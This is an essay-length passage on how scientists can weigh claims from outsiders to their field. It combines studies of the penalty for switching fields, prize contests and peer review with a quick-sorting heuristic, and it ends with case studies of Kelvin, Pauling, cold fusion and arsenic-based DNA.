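In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how far scientists had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals a new paper cites with the journals the same researcher had cited before. The measure ranges from zero, for a researcher who cites the same journals in the same proportions, to its maximum, for one who cites only journals she has never cited before. They did something similar for inventors and their patents.

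According to Nature Asia (2025), a study of researchers who moved away from their previous work based its main analysis on 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents from 1985 to 2015. The further researchers moved, the less impact their new work had. They found it harder to get their papers published, received fewer citations, and were less likely to write one of the 5% most cited papers. Patents showed the same pattern. This "pivot penalty" affects nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

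Scientists may change direction because their old work was going badly, in which case the weakest researchers would move the most. The pandemic helps address this concern because it drew researchers to COVID-19 for reasons that had little to do with how their careers were going. COVID-19 papers generally had a high impact because everyone wanted information, but the further their authors had moved from their earlier work, the lower the impact.

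People who change fields at the very start of their careers are also at a disadvantage. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, examined all 171,347 applications for doctoral study at a large public university from 2013 to 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. After adjusting for grades, test scores and other differences, applicants changing subject were on average 0.8 percentage points less likely to be admitted, compared with an overall admission rate of 15%. Those who enrolled took longer to graduate than their classmates, published about as much, and were no more likely to be among the top 20% of their year for publications or citations.

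The scientists in the first study had published in the new area, and the students went on to train in it, so all of them were better placed than the biologist. A claim emailed by someone who has done neither is probably less likely to be right.

### Citations as a measure of quality

Citations depend on how a paper was received as well as on how good it is. Scientists are more likely to read and cite people they have heard of, so physicists could overlook a good paper on accelerators because a biologist wrote it. Xiang and colleagues report that Hill and colleagues found some support for this, and that researchers who change fields leave behind their reputation and contacts as well as their expertise.

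Fields also differ in how much they cite. *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact* cites a study of Dutch physics programmes, which found that those publishing more outside physics had less impact than programmes at the core of the field. The gap was smaller when the researchers used relative measures of impact instead of raw citations.

But some of the evidence doesn't rely on citations, such as slower graduation and the lower market impact of patents by inventors who moved far from their field. Customers seldom know or care which field an inventor came from. The pandemic result also makes it unlikely that newcomers are cited less only because they choose unpopular topics. So the penalty probably reflects a real lack of expertise as well as a cool reception, although we can't tell from these studies how much is due to each.

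Citation counts don't measure whether a claim is true, since a false paper can collect hundreds of citations from people refuting it and a true one can go unread. The physicist can conclude that scientists tend to do worse outside their own area, but he can't calculate the probability that the biologist is wrong from the size of the citation penalty.

### Where outsiders do well

Companies sometimes publish a problem that their own scientists have failed to solve and offer a prize to anyone who can solve it. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 such problems that 26 firms had posted on the website InnoCentive. The firms judged the entries without knowing who had sent them and awarded prizes for 49 of the problems.

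Jeppesen and Lakhani asked entrants how far the problem lay outside their own expertise, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This effect is small and based on only 39 winners among the 320 people who gave complete answers. It was no longer statistically significant when they excluded entrants who had worked in teams. Still, people working outside their expertise did at least as well as those working within it.

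These outsiders were serious entrants. About 65% of those surveyed had doctorates, and the winners spent an average of 112 hours on their entries, compared with 33 for the others. Almost three quarters of the winners based their entries wholly or partly on existing solutions, their own or someone else's. They seem to have succeeded largely by recognising that an answer from elsewhere fitted the problem.

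The firms had also made the task much easier for them. Company scientists wrote two or three pages explaining each problem and what would count as a solution, which nobody does for a biologist who doubts a background correction. Even so, each problem attracted about ten entries, and only 75 of the roughly 1,640 total entries won, or about 1 in 22.

Outsiders can also revive a field after its leading scientist dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared small areas of biomedical research affected by the early deaths of 452 eminent scientists with similar areas whose leading scientists were still alive. The dead scientists' collaborators published about 21% fewer papers in the area, while people who had never worked with them published 8.6% more. The table shows how the change in non-collaborators' output varied with how highly cited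 the papers eventually became.

| Eventual citation rank of the paper | Change in the number of papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (not significant) |
| Second quarter | +1% (not significant) |
| Third quarter | +3% (not significant) |
| Top 25% to top 5% | +13% |
| Top 5% to top 1% | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the area before. They worked on its mainstream questions but drew on newer research and research from outside the area. They don't seem to have overturned what specialists there believed.

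Few of the dead scientists had had the power to keep anyone out. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous person. If so, specialists in a field with one dominant figure shouldn't take a lack of outside criticism as a sign that there is nothing to criticise. However, these outsiders were other biomedical researchers, who had much more in common with the specialists than most letter-writers do.

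The most favourable evidence for distant outsiders comes from *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023), which analysed millions of papers and patents. Shi and Evans measured how far each paper's authors had moved from their own field by comparing the journal that printed the paper with the journals they usually published in. Biomedical papers whose authors had moved furthest were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10% most cited of their year. The pattern was even stronger in physics, but it didn't appear in patents.

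Sociologists have long suspected that scientists on the margins of a field are especially likely to innovate in it. Thomas Gieryn and Richard Hirsh tested this in 1983 on scientists in X-ray astronomy and found no consistent link between marginality and innovation. Other researchers disputed their conclusion, partly over how to measure marginality. A scientist might count as marginal because she is young, trained in another subject or employed at a minor university. With so many definitions, people looking back at a famous innovator can nearly always find one that fits.

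### A lower average with more exceptional successes

Outsiders can do worse than specialists on average and still produce more of the very best work, if the quality of their work varies more. As an invented example, suppose we could score every contribution to a field. Specialists' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Outsiders' scores average only 45, but their standard deviation is 15.

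| Score | Specialists who score higher | Outsiders who score higher |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 37% |
| 60 | 16% | 16% |
| 70 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| 80 | 0.13% | 0.98% |

Outsiders are less likely than specialists to do decent work but about seven times as likely to do outstanding work. Still, fewer than 1 in 100 outsiders score above 80, so a specialist should expect to be disappointed by an outsider's claim.

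Real outsiders don't fit this picture neatly. In the example, outsiders are ahead of specialists when we count only work as good as the specialists' top 5%, but Hill and colleagues found that researchers who move further from their earlier work write fewer papers in the top 5%. If outsiders do produce more than their share of great work, their advantage must either start above that level or depend on something that removes their failures.

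Prize contests filter out failures, because a firm needs only one good answer and can discard the rest. The more entries it gets, and the more they differ, the better the best one is likely to be. Peer review filters out some failures for journals, and Shi and Evans looked only at papers that had passed it. But this filtering can't fully explain their result, because the 25.8 million papers Hill and colleagues studied had also been published.

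The two studies also measured different things. If the biologist writes about carbon in DNA extraction for a physics journal, she is far from her field by Shi and Evans's measure, because physicists will read the paper. She may still be close to it by Hill and colleagues' measure, because she can cite the same journals as before. She would be far from it by that measure if she wrote about accelerator design and cited only physics. The two results may be compatible if outsiders tend to do well when they bring what they already know to a new audience, and badly when they take up a subject they don't know. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits the contest winners who reused existing solutions.

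### Do reviewers mark down unfamiliar work?

Specialists may also underrate outsiders. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned research proposals to expert reviewers. The reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws. In *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, Lindell Bromham and colleagues (2016) found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal to Australia's main research council was, the less likely it was to win a grant.

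Neither result proves that the reviewers were unfair, because novel and interdisciplinary proposals may have been worse. For example, the students who changed subject had slightly lower undergraduate grades, averaging about 3.53 out of 4, than other applicants, who averaged about 3.61.

If reviewers unfairly expect more from outsiders, the outsiders they accept should turn out better than everyone else they accept. Shi and Evans's published papers fit this pattern, since those by distant authors became hits more often. The doctoral students don't, since those who had changed subject were no better than their classmates and took longer to finish. This test is crude because it compares averages, while unfairness would show up mainly in borderline cases. The results suggest that any bias differs from place to place.

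Judging work without knowing who did it may help. Jeppesen and Lakhani counted women as social outsiders because they have often been excluded from the inner circles of science. Women made up 11.4% of contest entrants and 15.2% of winners, a difference that was statistically significant in their main analysis. Only nine winners were women, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

The physicist's first reaction to a strange email is weak evidence of whether its claim is right. Suppose he dislikes 99% of wrong claims from outsiders when he first reads them, and 90% of right ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.90 divided by 0.99, or 0.91. If he started by giving the biologist a 2% chance of being right, disliking her email should lower it only to about 1.8%. He should ignore the feeling and try to name a specific mistake, which would be much stronger evidence. If he can't find one,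 he may only be reacting to her odd terminology.

### Why famous outsiders mislead

Outsiders whose claims have been rejected often cite other outsiders who were right. A favourite example is Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist whose theory of continental drift was rejected by geologists for decades. But we remember these people because they turned out to be right, and most outsiders who were wrong have been forgotten.

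Suppose that outsiders made 10,000 bold claims about a field over a century, and 20 were right. Historians and journalists cover 10 of the correct claims and 10 of the 9,980 wrong ones. They cover those wrong ones because they did some harm or had a famous author. Someone who reads all 20 stories will find that half of the claims in them were right, although only 1 in 500 of all the claims was.

The contests are more useful than the stories because InnoCentive recorded the failures. Shi and Evans had no such record for science, and they point out that papers that never passed peer review are mostly inaccessible.

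Rejection should make outsiders a little less confident in their claims, although they sometimes treat it as a sign that they have found something important. With the physicist's numbers, wrong claims are rejected slightly more often than right ones. But right claims are still rejected much too often for rejection to prove anything, so specialists shouldn't cite it as an argument either.

### Sorting claims quickly

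Specialists now have far more to read. Monthly submissions to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics, roughly doubled in two years to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each person to submitting two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), it called the limit a stopgap in response to AI and said its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". A limit on each person doesn't stop more people from submitting, and submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

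Much of this growth comes from specialists, who use AI too. FQxI's *Risky Business* (2026), an article from a physics foundation, describes a study of 41 million papers in which researchers who wrote with AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't. AI has also made it easy for an outsider to write something that looks like a physics paper, so correct terminology and neat equations no longer suggest that the writer has spent time with the literature. But an outsider with a good model can now do much better work than most of the people in these studies could. The physicist therefore needs to judge the claim itself, and can start with four questions.

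1. Does it deal with the objections that specialists would raise? The writer should know the main reason why people in the field believe the opposite, and should have an answer to it. Someone who has never heard of the reason may still be right, but probably hasn't looked very hard.
2. Does it make a prediction that he can check? The best kind is one that would be surprising if the claim were false, and that he can test cheaply, preferably with data he already has.
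3. Does it explain why specialists missed it? A good explanation is specific. They may have lacked an instrument, or never seen a certain kind of sample. "They are all protecting their careers" would explain why they missed anything at all, so it says nothing about this claim.
4. Has anyone from the field worked on it? A co-author or adviser who knows the field will usually have caught the well-known mistakes.

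The fourth question deserves the least weight. A referee from the new subject seems to have helped the doctoral applicants, cutting the estimated admission penalty for changing subject by about three quarters. The reduction was statistically significant on two measures of distance but not on the main one. It also shows only that admissions committees found the referee reassuring, not that the applicants were better. Most winners in the prize contests had consulted nobody outside their own team, and didn't need to, because the firms' scientists had already explained the problem to them.

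The second question is the hardest to answer with a fake. A language model can discuss known objections and write a plausible story about why everybody missed something, but it can't make a false prediction come true. In mathematics, a specialist can ask for a machine-checked proof, with the precautions described earlier.

The engineer's email is unconvincing. He predicts that carbon-14 decays faster in summer. The physicist can check this, but the laboratory's year-round measurements of samples of known age would already have shown the difference. The engineer doesn't mention those measurements or explain how thousands of other physicists could have missed the effect.

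How seriously the physicist should take the biologist's claim depends on what she wrote. If she wrote only that the correction is wrong, he has nothing to check. It is more useful if she wrote that the correction may leave out the carbon in her extraction chemicals. This explains why the physicists might have missed the problem, since they have never seen her chemicals. She can also test it by extracting different amounts of DNA of known age. Each extraction adds roughly the same amount of stray carbon, so if she is right, the smallest samples should give the least accurate results.

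A quick sort like this will sometimes reject a claim that is right, but it can save a lot of time. Suppose the physicist gets 50 claims a year, one of which is right, and needs an afternoon to read each one properly. He spends ten minutes on each instead, and the questions let through 80% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones. After about eight hours of sorting, he has five or six claims to read properly. About one in seven of those will be right, compared with one in 50 at the start, and in most years he will find the right one. If being wrong about the correction would ruin hundreds of published dates, he should let more claims through, because missing a right one would do much more harm than wasting a few afternoons.

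The scientist can also answer some of the claims that fail. Stating the main objection in one sentence takes a minute, and the outsider's reply will often settle the matter. Some people will just repeat the claim, like the man in Anderson's example who kept saying there were no transitional fossils. Others will have looked into the objection and found an answer, or will thank the scientist and drop the idea.

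## Outside claims that were later overturned

A physicist loses little by ignoring an engineer who thinks carbon-14 decays faster in summer. Outsiders like Lord Kelvin and Linus Pauling, who were brilliant scientists with worked-out arguments, are much harder to judge. The two chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989 and the team that reported arsenic in a bacterium's DNA in 2010 also had good reputations and published in respectable journals. Four famous failures can't show how often outsiders are wrong, but in each case a careful reader could have noticed a problem before anyone settled the matter.

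### Kelvin on the age of the Earth

In the mid-19th century, many British geologists believed they could assume the Earth was as old as they liked. The physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, thought this broke the laws of thermodynamics, which he had helped establish. The ground gets hotter with depth, so heat is flowing out of the Earth, and a finite planet can't lose heat at that rate forever.

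In *On the Secular Cooling of the Earth*, a paper he read in 1862, Thomson used this heat flow to estimate the Earth's age. He assumed that the Earth began as solid rock at one high temperature, that its surface cooled almost at once, and that heat has since reached the surface only by conduction. The cooled outer layer thickens over time, so the temperature rises less steeply with depth. *Kelvin, Perry and the Age of the Earth*, a 2007 American Scientist article by the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter, compares this to putting a hot turkey in a freezer. The outer centimetre has cooled after 5 minutes and the outer two centimetres after 20, so the temperature gradient halves when the cooling time quadruples.

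If T is the initial temperature (measured from that of the surface), κ is the thermal diffusivity, which says how fast heat spreads through rock, and t is the time since cooling began, the gradient G at the surface is:

> G = T ÷ √(πκt)

Solving for t, as Eremenko (2021), in *Kelvin’s estimate of the age of the Earth*, does, gives Kelvin's formula:

> age = T² ÷ (πκG²)

Kelvin took 7,000 °F as the temperature of melting rock. Measurements near Edinburgh gave him a diffusivity of 400 square feet per year, and he used the commonly accepted gradient of 1 °F for every 50 feet of depth:

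> age = 7,000² ÷ (3.14 × 400 × 0.02²) ≈ 98 million years

Kelvin's formula squares both the Earth's assumed initial temperature (T) and the rate at which temperature rises with depth (G), so the answer is sensitive to both. A melting temperature of 10,000 °F would give about 200 million years. Kelvin admitted that scientists were "very ignorant" of how hot rock behaves and allowed a range from 20 million to 400 million years. But better measurements would not have corrected his estimate. American Scientist reports that his calculation still gives between 24 million and 96 million years with the best modern values, although the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old.

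Kelvin was an excellent mathematician and perhaps the greatest physicist of his time, and geologists could not fault his calculation. In 1867 the geologist Andrew Ramsay told him that neither of them could follow the other's reasons, and Kelvin replied that Ramsay could understand the physics perfectly if he put his mind to it. The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, then president of the Geological Society of London, came closer to answering Kelvin. His *Geological Reform* (1869) asked whether the Earth was really "nothing but a cooling mass" and suggested that chemical reactions underground might supply heat. Huxley had no evidence for this, and he said that 100 or 200 million years might be enough for geologists anyway.

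Most geologists gave way and accepted an age of about 100 million years. Kelvin then reduced his figure, and by 1897 he thought the Earth's age was nearer 20 million than 40 million years. In 1899 the geologist Archibald Geikie, in *Address to the Geological Section*, complained that Kelvin had never taken any notice of the geologists' evidence. Physicists said that wind, water and volcanoes must have worked faster in the past, when the Earth had more energy. Geikie answered that some of the oldest layered rocks in Scotland contain smoothly rounded pebbles and rippled sand like those on the shores of quiet lakes today. His own estimate of 100 million years for all the layered rocks was also far too low, which shows how much the geologists had yielded to Kelvin.

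John Perry, an engineer who had once been Kelvin's assistant, found the mistake in Kelvin's argument. He first tried to persuade Kelvin privately. In 1895 he wrote in *Nature* that it was hopeless to expect Kelvin to have made an error in calculation, so Perry questioned the assumptions instead. If heat moves more easily deep in the Earth than near the surface, the hot interior keeps warming the bottom of the outer layer. The layer then stops thickening, and the gradient stays steep for much longer. Convection, in which hot material rises and cooler material sinks, is one way heat could move more easily at depth.

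A simplified version of Perry's calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a solid lid 50 km thick covers an interior that convection keeps well mixed. A gradient of 36 °C per km, which is Kelvin's figure in modern units, means that the interior is now at about 1,800 °C. If it started at Kelvin's 3,900 °C and lost heat only through the lid, the time it has taken to cool is:

> time = (Earth's radius × lid thickness) ÷ (3κ) × ln(3,900 ÷ 1,800) ≈ 2.8 billion × 0.77 ≈ 2.2 billion years

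Perry found that the measured temperature gradient was consistent with any age up to 2 or 3 billion years. Changing one assumption had raised the upper limit on the Earth's age more than 20-fold.

Kelvin answered a weaker version of the argument, Perry's suggestion that rock might conduct heat better when it is hot. His reply, reprinted in Scientific American's *Lord Kelvin on the Age of the Earth*, gave measurements showing that the conductivity of basalt and marble hardly changed with temperature, and that the conductivity of three other rocks fell as they got hotter. Because of these measurements, an 1895 article, *On the Age of the World*, concluded that Perry's hypothesis was almost certainly unsupported. But convection doesn't require hot rock to conduct better. Kelvin rejected a fluid interior because the tides showed that the Earth is as rigid as steel. Perry pointed out that passages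 in mines slowly close up, so rock that is rigid for a day may flow over a billion years. Kelvin had a demonstration of this in his own laboratory, where bullets took months to sink through a layer of stiff shoemaker's wax.

Radioactive dating eventually settled the Earth's age. Many scientists believe that radioactivity also explains Kelvin's mistake, because radioactive elements give off heat inside the Earth that he didn't know about. Burchfield (1975), in *Lord Kelvin and the Age of the Earth*, the standard history, holds that the discovery of radioactivity destroyed the basis of Kelvin's calculations. England and his colleagues disagree. Radioactivity supplies about half of the heat leaving the Earth, but that heat is produced throughout a mantle 2,900 km thick. In 100 million years, conduction can bring heat to the surface only from the outermost 100 km, about 5% of the mantle's volume.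 Adding radioactivity to Kelvin's model therefore hardly changes the answer, while adding convection changes it enormously. Physics Today's *A broader picture of Rutherford's geophysicists* points out that Kelvin could have come much closer to the true age by dividing the Earth's total heat by its rate of heat loss. With modern figures, that gives around 10 billion years.

Three weaknesses in Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age were visible before radioactive dating settled the question. The whole estimate depended on an untested assumption about the Earth's interior, which Huxley had questioned in 1869. By March 1895, Kelvin had narrowed his range from 20–400 million years to about 24 million, although nobody had learned how heat moves at great depth. He had also not explained the geologists' evidence. His calculation that the Sun could not have shone for much more than 100 million years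 looked like independent support, but it assumed that the Sun had no unknown source of energy. The Sun does have one, nuclear fusion, so that estimate was also too low.

Geology still benefited from Kelvin's intervention. Burchfield credits him with much of the field's shift towards measurement, and Geikie, who rejected his conclusion, thanked him for making geologists revise their chronology. Kelvin was right that the Earth has a finite age and that physics could help determine it.

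### Pauling on vitamin C and cancer

Linus Pauling won the 1954 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and had already changed medicine by showing that sickle cell anaemia comes from an abnormal form of haemoglobin. He also worked with a specialist, the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron, who gave cancer patients about 10 grams of vitamin C a day, more than 100 times what a healthy adult needs. But Pauling lacked experience in testing treatments on patients.

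In 1976 Cameron and Pauling compared 100 of Cameron's patients on vitamin C, all with cancer that doctors considered untreatable, with 1,000 past patients from the same hospital. They matched each patient on vitamin C with ten others of the same sex, similar age and the same type of cancer. After doctors judged their disease untreatable, the patients on vitamin C lived for an average of more than 210 days, compared with 50 days for the others.

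Cancer specialists objected that the two groups might differ in ways that the matching had missed. In 1982 William DeWys of the US National Cancer Institute pointed out that Cameron had probably declared his patients untreatable much earlier in their illness than other doctors had. For example, two patients might enter hospital on the same day with the same cancer and both die 200 days later. If one doctor gives up on treatment after 50 days and the other after 150, then measured from that point the first patient survives for 150 days and the second for 50, though the disease took the same course in both.

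Doctors at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota avoided this problem by assigning patients to vitamin C or a placebo at random, without telling patients or doctors who was getting which. Their trials and some more recent ones gave these results:

| Trial | Patients | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic, 1979, various advanced cancers | 123 analysed | 10 g a day by mouth or placebo | Median survival of about 7 weeks in both groups |
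| Mayo Clinic, 1985, advanced bowel cancer | 100 | 10 g a day by mouth or placebo | No difference in survival or in how soon the cancer grew |
| China, 2022, bowel cancer that had spread | 442 | Chemotherapy with or without vitamin C drips | Median survival of 20.7 months with vitamin C and 19.7 without (not significant) |
| Iowa, 2024, pancreatic cancer that had spread | 34 | Chemotherapy with or without vitamin C drips | Median survival of 16 months with vitamin C and 8.3 without |
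| United States, 2024, prostate cancer that had spread | 47 | Chemotherapy with vitamin C drips or placebo drips | Stopped early because vitamin C was unlikely to show a benefit |

After the 1979 trial, Pauling objected that nearly all the Mayo patients had already had chemotherapy, which might have damaged the immune system that vitamin C was supposed to help. Few of Cameron's patients had been given chemotherapy. The objection was reasonable, and the Mayo doctors tested it in 1985 on patients who had never had chemotherapy. Pauling then objected that they had stopped the vitamin C when a patient's cancer grew, after a median of about two and a half months, whereas Cameron's patients took it indefinitely. Ballantyne relates that Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

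The second objection is weaker. A treatment that quadruples survival should have some visible effect within ten weeks, particularly in patients who, on Cameron's figures, would otherwise have lived about seven. Each objection also added a condition that Cameron and Pauling had not tested. Supporters can defend a claim this way through any number of failed trials, unless they run a good trial under the conditions they prefer. Cameron thought it would be unethical to withhold vitamin C from half his patients, so he and Pauling never ran such a trial.

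Neither side gave much weight at the time to a better objection, which was that Cameron usually started patients on a vitamin C drip, while the Mayo patients only swallowed capsules. In 2004 researchers at the US National Institutes of Health found that the gut absorbs only a limited amount of vitamin C, and calculated that a large drip could raise its level in the blood to about 60 times the level reached with the largest tolerable dose by mouth. The Mayo trials therefore provided little evidence about the effects of drips.

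The recent trials fill part of that gap. The largest found no overall benefit, although patients whose tumours had a mutation in the RAS genes went 9.2 months before their cancer grew, compared with 7.8 months for similar patients not given vitamin C. Findings in one subgroup of a trial that fails overall often don't replicate. The pancreatic result is striking, but it comes from only 34 patients. It may still lead to a useful drug, but that wouldn't show that Pauling was right, because he argued that vitamin C on its own, including when taken by mouth, would greatly prolong the lives of most people with advanced cancer.

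By 1976 a reader could already see that the study had not randomized its patients and that the date from which it measured survival depended on a doctor's judgment. The size of the effect was another warning, since few cancer drugs quadruple survival in patients for whom nothing else works. Ballantyne notes that manufacturers of vitamin C tablets paid for Pauling's campaign. That doesn't mean he was insincere, but it was a reason to want evidence from somebody else.

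### Cold fusion

On 23 March 1989, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. They had passed an electric current between a palladium rod and a platinum wire in heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium (hydrogen with an extra neutron). Palladium soaks up large amounts of deuterium. According to their paper, published in April, some rods gave off more than 10 watts of excess heat per cubic centimetre for over 120 hours. No chemical reaction could account for so much energy, so they concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing.

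Fleischmann was one of the world's leading electrochemists and Pons headed the University of Utah's chemistry department, so measuring heat in an electrochemical cell was part of their own field, but detecting nuclear radiation was not. Their question about cold fusion spanned both fields, and simple arithmetic could check the nuclear half.

When two deuterium nuclei fuse, about half the time they make helium-3 and a neutron, and about half the time tritium and a proton. The average energy released is about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules, so one watt of heat requires:

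> 1 ÷ (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 trillion fusions a second, or about 850 billion neutrons a second

Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000 neutrons a second, some 20 million times fewer than ordinary fusion would emit while producing one watt of heat. A cell producing that much heat by ordinary fusion would have given someone standing a metre away a fatal dose of radiation within an hour or so. Fleischmann and Pons acknowledged the mismatch in their paper and attributed most of the heat to an unknown nuclear process. The neutrons they had offered as evidence of fusion therefore could not explain the heat.

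The evidence for neutrons soon came into doubt too. Hydrogen in the water around the cell should capture some neutrons and emit gamma rays with an energy of 2.22 million electronvolts, and Fleischmann and Pons published a graph with a peak at that energy. In May 1989 Richard Petrasso and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out in *Nature* that the peak was about half the minimum width that type of detector could produce. It also lacked the step that real gamma rays leave at a slightly lower energy. They concluded that the peak probably came from the instrument. A nuclear physicist would have checked the shape of the peak first, but a chemist could easily have missed these problems.

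In those weeks, an outsider would have heard different opinions depending on whom she asked. Thousands of chemists at a meeting in Dallas in April applauded Pons, while most nuclear physicists were sceptical. Several laboratories announced partial confirmations and then withdrew them. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, for example, reported detecting neutrons but found within days that their detector was responding to heat.

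More careful experiments then failed to find cold fusion. Nathan Lewis, an electrochemist at the California Institute of Technology, tried many versions of the experiment with physicist colleagues and found no excess heat, neutrons, gamma rays, tritium or helium. Scientists at Harwell, Britain's nuclear research centre, also found nothing, even with Fleischmann's advice. The physicist Michael Salamon and colleagues ran probably the most telling test, placing detectors beside the cells in Pons's laboratory for about five weeks and seeing no sign of fusion. In November 1989 a panel advising the US Department of Energy found the evidence unpersuasive, and a 2004 review for the department reached much the same conclusion.

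Supporters replied that the cells that failed had not absorbed enough deuterium. Curtis Berlinguette, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, and about 30 other researchers investigated this objection with funding from Google. Their 2019 report in *Nature*, *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion*, describes hundreds of experiments, none of which produced the claimed effects. They also found it very hard to load palladium with as much deuterium as supporters say is necessary, and to be sure that they had done so. Their results made cold fusion less likely without ruling out every version of it.

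In 2025, *Nature* published a second paper from Berlinguette's laboratory. The team fired deuterium ions at a palladium target, which causes ordinary fusion at a very low rate, and used electrolysis to push more deuterium in from the other side. This raised the fusion rate by about 15% on average, which the team established by counting neutrons, the evidence that Fleischmann and Pons had lacked. The device used about 15 watts and produced about a billionth of a watt, so the result doesn't support the 1989 claim, though headlines about it could easily mislead an outsider. The work does suggest that electrochemists can contribute to fusion research when they work with people who can measure fusion.

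The strongest warning sign was in the original paper, where the reported heat implied millions of times more neutrons than were detected. The paper also lacked a proper comparison with ordinary water, which should have produced no fusion. When someone at the Dallas meeting asked about this, Pons answered that ordinary water was not necessarily a good baseline. The university had announced the discovery before physicists could read the paper, so for more than two weeks outsiders had little to judge the claim by except television reports and the chemists' reputations.

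### Bacteria with arsenic in their DNA

Phosphate links the units of DNA in every known organism. Arsenic sits directly below phosphorus in the periodic table, and arsenate is so similar to phosphate that cells take it up, which is one reason arsenate is poisonous. In December 2010 Felisa Wolfe-Simon and 11 colleagues reported in *Science* that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California, could build its DNA with arsenic when phosphorus was scarce. NASA had already advertised a press conference about a finding that would affect the search for extraterrestrial life.

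The team grew the bacterium with plenty of arsenate and no added phosphate, and it multiplied. They then extracted its DNA and found signs of arsenic using mass spectrometry and intense X-rays, as Universe Today's *Scientists from Arsenic Bacteria Paper Respond to Criticisms* describes. Wolfe-Simon was an early-career researcher in Ronald Oremland's US Geological Survey laboratory, which had studied arsenic-using microbes for years. The team specialized in how microbes live with arsenic, but they were closer to being outsiders on the chemistry of DNA.

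Chemists objected at once that arsenic-based DNA would fall apart in water. The microbiologist Norman Pace made the same point to the journalist Carl Zimmer in *Of Arsenic and Aliens*, and Zimmer wrote in *Arsenic life creates a new blogger* (2011) that the chemist Steven Benner had expressed his scepticism "early and often". In 2011 Mostafa Fekry and colleagues estimated that half of the arsenic links in such a molecule would break within 0.06 seconds at room temperature, compared with about 30 million years for the links in ordinary DNA. The team that had reported the arsenic-based DNA suggested that something inside the cell might protect the links, but they had taken the DNA out of the cell and handled it in water, and it had stayed in long pieces.

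In *Preliminary Response to Questions Concerning the Science Article* (RRResearch, 2010), a blog post written two weeks after publication, the microbiologist Rosie Redfield noted that the researchers had precipitated the DNA with alcohol only once, although clean DNA needs at least two rounds of extraction and precipitation. They had also skipped washing it and the usual final clean-up on a column, so loose arsenate from the growth medium could have stuck to the DNA. The medium also contained traces of phosphate, which might have been enough for a bacterium that needs little of it to grow (Science Chronicle, 2025). Any biologist who routinely extracts DNA could have spotted the missing steps without knowing much about arsenic.

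A calculation with invented numbers shows why those steps mattered so much. Suppose that, given the chemists' argument, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the bacterium has arsenic in its DNA. The team would detect arsenic 90% of the time if it does, but also 20% of the time if it doesn't, because of contamination. Detecting arsenic then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the probability only to about 0.45%. If thorough purification, which takes an hour or two of routine laboratory work, had cut the 20% to 0.1%, the ratio would have been 900 and the probability about 47%.

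*Science* published eight critical comments and the team's response in 2011, then two studies in July 2012 that used the team's own strain, according to Astronomy's *Science retracts controversial ‘arsenic life’ paper*. Marshall Reaves, Redfield and colleagues purified DNA from cells grown with abundant arsenate and scarce phosphate. They found a little loose arsenate but none built into the DNA, which didn't fall apart in water as arsenic-based DNA should. Tobias Erb and colleagues showed that the bacterium could grow on 1.7 micromoles of phosphate per litre, a tiny amount, but not on less than 0.3, however much arsenate they supplied. GFAJ-1 tolerates arsenic extremely well but still needs phosphorus. In a statement quoted in Science News' *Arsenic-based life gets even more toxic*, *Science* said the new research "clearly shows" that the bacterium can't substitute arsenic for phosphorus.

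*Science* didn't retract the paper until 24 July 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) explains that in 2012 the journal reserved editors' retractions for manipulated data, but it now also retracts papers whose experiments don't support their main conclusions. The editors stressed that they had never suspected fraud, and they accepted responsibility for publishing the paper.

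Most of the authors objected, writing that they stood by their data and that disputes about interpretation are a normal part of science and shouldn't lead to a retraction. One of them, Ariel Anbar, said they had answered the contamination argument in 2011 and that the 2012 studies had not faithfully reproduced their conditions. Anbar also complained that the retraction notice didn't mention contamination. The editors gave that reason only in a blog post, which the authors first saw when a reporter sent it to them.

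The complaint about the procedure seems fair, but Wolfe-Simon and her co-authors have a weaker case on the science. Bruce Alberts, who edited *Science* when the paper appeared, asked why they had not done the obvious experiments in the years since if they believed it was right. They could easily have started by purifying the DNA more thoroughly and testing it again. The mistake was not theirs alone. Sanders (2025), in *The ‘arsenic life’ paper’s retraction is good*, also blames reviewers, editors and journalists. Wolfe-Simon left science after intense criticism online, although she had 11 co-authors.

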